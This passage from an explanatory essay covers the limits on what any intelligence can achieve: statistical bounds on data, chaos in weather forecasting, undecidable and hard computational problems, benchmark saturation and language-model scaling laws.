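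Leike and Hutter call such reference machines unnatural, but researchers have no agreed test for a natural one. Özkural proposes using the laws of physics as the reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the reason for giving simple environments more weight. Every reference machine gives a maximum score, but until researchers agree on a machine, they cannot use the formula to settle whether humans are close to that maximum. The formula also cannot serve directly as a test, because no program can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) had to approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

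### Limits of data

Some questions have no precise answer in the available data, however intelligent the reasoner. Suppose someone flips a coin n times to estimate p, its chance of landing heads. For any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average),

standard error ≥ √(p(1 − p)/n)

Any unbiased estimate of a fair coin's probability of heads from 100 flips has a standard error of at least 0.05, by a theorem called the Cramér–Rao bound. The share of flips that land heads already reaches this bound, so extra intelligence cannot produce a more precise unbiased estimate from the same flips. Halving the error takes 400 flips in total.

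A biased method can do better if its assumptions are right. Someone who knows that most coins are nearly fair could add 50 imaginary heads and 50 imaginary tails to the 100 real flips. For a fair coin, this halves the standard error to 0.025. But if the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the estimates will centre on 60 per cent. Prior knowledge can therefore replace some data, but somebody had to obtain that knowledge first.

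More data of the same kind may not help either. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients choose a drug and 420 of them recover. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have recovered on it, so the recovery rate if everyone had taken the drug could be anywhere from 42 per cent (if none of them would have) to 82 per cent (if all of them would have). Data from a million patients who chose in the same way would leave the same range. Doctors can eliminate it by assigning the drug at random, or narrow it with assumptions about why patients chose as they did. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* examines how a superintelligence would cope with missing data of this sort.

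Collecting the right data can also take time, however fast a system thinks. A trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, unless a simulation can replace it. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI trained on as much text as a modern system, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that this AI could work out general relativity. This is a judgement about current methods, not a proof, but it is plausible because the AI would lack the observations that guided later physicists.

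### Limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow until they ruin a forecast. If errors double every 1.5 days, measuring k times more accurately extends the forecast by

1.5 × log₂ k days

Tenfold better measurement therefore adds about five days to the forecast range, and a hundredfold improvement adds about ten. Returns diminish steeply, but this formula sets no upper limit on the range, and a millionfold improvement would add 30 days.

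*Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) describes a standard test case, a three-equation model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Errors in the model grow by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time, or about 1.1 of the model's time units. Machine-learning programs have followed the model's path for longer than one Lyapunov time, but they can do so without overcoming chaos, because an error of one part in a million takes almost 14 Lyapunov times to reach full size.

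In 1969 Lorenz argued that prediction of the real atmosphere may have a limit that no improvement in measurement can remove. Air moves in swirls of many sizes, and errors in small swirls grow faster than errors in large ones. Better instruments confine the errors to smaller swirls, but those errors spread faster.

Suppose that errors in swirls half the size of a storm take 5 days to spoil the storm's forecast. Errors in swirls half that size take 3.1 days to affect the next size up, and each further step takes 63 per cent as long as the one before. The times are then 5, 3.1, 2, 1.2 days and so on, which add up to less than 14 days however many steps there are. Lorenz himself calculated forecast limits of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

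*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to earlier work by Jule Charney and colleagues, and challenges it. The study adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts and obtained useful predictions for at least 33 days. But the adjustments relied on knowledge of the weather that followed, which a real forecaster does not have. They also helped less in a second weather model, so some of the gain probably came from cancelling out the first model's own errors. The result suggests that two weeks may not be the final limit, but it does not provide a way to make 33-day forecasts.

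The limit also depends on what is being predicted. *Energetics, skeletal dynamics and long-term predictions in Kolmogorov-Lorenz systems* (2007) gives a prediction horizon of 10 to 15 days for certain large weather disturbances, but notes that changes between broad weather patterns are much more predictable. A forecaster can be confident that July will be warmer than January in London without knowing whether it will rain there on 14 July.

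### Limits of computation

Some problems have no general solution even with unlimited time and memory. The best known is deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a checking program could always do this. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

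Mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no single method can solve every case. Leike and Hutter note that planning is undecidable in general for an agent that sees only part of its environment. Good plans are still possible, just as we can tell that many programs stop even though no checker works for all programs.

Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Suppose a machine has 60 on-off switches and only one combination works. A computer that tests a billion combinations per second would need up to 37 years to try them all. A computer a million times faster would need up to 19 minutes, but adding 20 switches would raise that to about 38 years.

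Testing every possibility is rarely the best method, and for many important problems nobody has proved that the time must grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations in 2026 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that one standard puzzle about satisfying many conditions at once needs exponential time. If a refutation holds up, some problems will be easier than most experts assumed. Other problems have been proved to need exponential time in the worst case, such as finding the best move in chess on boards of unlimited size.

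The usual reply is that an approximate answer is often enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that many of these limits describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computing. For example, the shortest delivery route through hundreds of towns is hard to find in general, but a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 quickly finds a route at most 50 per cent longer than the best. Practical methods usually come much closer, and a route that is only 2 per cent too long wastes little fuel.

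An almost correct answer can be useless, as with a key that is wrong in one digit. Sometimes even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. Suppose the task is to label statements true or false so that as many conditions as possible are met, and each condition is met if at least one of three different statements has the label it requires. Random labels meet seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing noticeably more than that in every case is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

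Better methods can therefore matter more than better hardware. Genewein and colleagues observe that in almost every realistic setting, including chess, extra computing power alone does not make brute-force search work. Programs improved mainly by learning which possibilities to ignore. A limit on exhaustive search does not rule out such gains in intelligence.

### When a task has nothing left to improve

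A perfect player of noughts and crosses, like a perfect player of checkers, cannot improve. Many children learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could outperform them only at other tasks.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems, gives a measured example. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

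Epoch also combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The systems were still improving even though Tier 4 had run out of problems for them to solve.

The index relies on a method called benchmark stitching, which estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each test together. If a system's ability exceeds a test's difficulty by x, its expected score is roughly

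1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where the units of x depend on how sharply the test separates systems. At x = 0 the score is 50 per cent, at 2 it is 88, at 4 it is 98 and at 6 it is 99.8. Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the last step adds less than 2 points. A harder test would show the improvement that the old one hides.

The index has weaknesses too. Its points have no natural unit, so a 10-point rise may not represent the same gain at different levels. It also needs tests that the best systems have not yet mastered. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a rising score on problems with known answers means equal progress at finding new ideas.

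AI can keep improving even if the returns on added resources diminish steeply. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing hardware gets 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these increase "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, roughly tenfold a year. Epoch reports that the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On these rough figures, each further 14 points takes ten times the effective compute of the previous 14.

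### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe these returns more precisely. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as a power of the resources used to train it. By their estimate, ten times as much computing reduced the error by about 11 per cent. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law that also includes a floor:

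error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values. D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The table starts with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and each later row multiplies both numbers by ten. The last column converts the error into the equivalent number of equally likely choices for the next token.

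| Parameters and tokens | Computing | Predicted error | Error above the floor | Equivalent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 | 6.9 |
| 10 times each | 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
| 100 times each | 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 times each | 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| No limit | no limit | 1.69 | 0 | 5.4 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing removes about half of a language model's remaining avoidable error. Some error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can reliably guess the next word after "My sister's name is" without knowing the family. A perfect model would give each name the correct probability, but its top prediction would still often be wrong.

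The height of the floor is uncertain, because researchers infer it from models well above it. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same results and estimated the floor at 1.82, slightly higher than the error the original formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing. The floor applies to predicting a certain kind of text, and nothing ties it to the level of human intelligence. For example, perfectly predicting the next line of a new proof could require more mathematical skill than any person has.

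Small reductions in error can also have large practical effects. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5 per cent it has the same chance of completing 138, and at 0.1 per cent about 690. Akshit Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They also found that language models made more mistakes when their earlier work contained errors, so real systems can do worse than these figures suggest.

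The two readings are compatible. If the chance of a mistake at each step fell in proportion to the avoidable error in the table, a hundredfold increase in computing would double the length of task a system could complete. Each doubling could be very useful to a user even though it required a hundred times more computing. But nobody has a reliable formula for converting errors in predicting text into mistakes in real work, and those mistakes could fall faster or slower than the prediction errors.

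Scaling laws also hold only for a given method and kind of data. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates from 2025 that algorithms now become about six times as efficient each year, so later systems can reach the same performance with less computing. They also cite a forecast that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, and evidence that a model can get worse when trained repeatedly on its own output. Self-generated data did work for DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won each game. In subjects without such a clear check, more computing can produce more answers without identifying the right ones.
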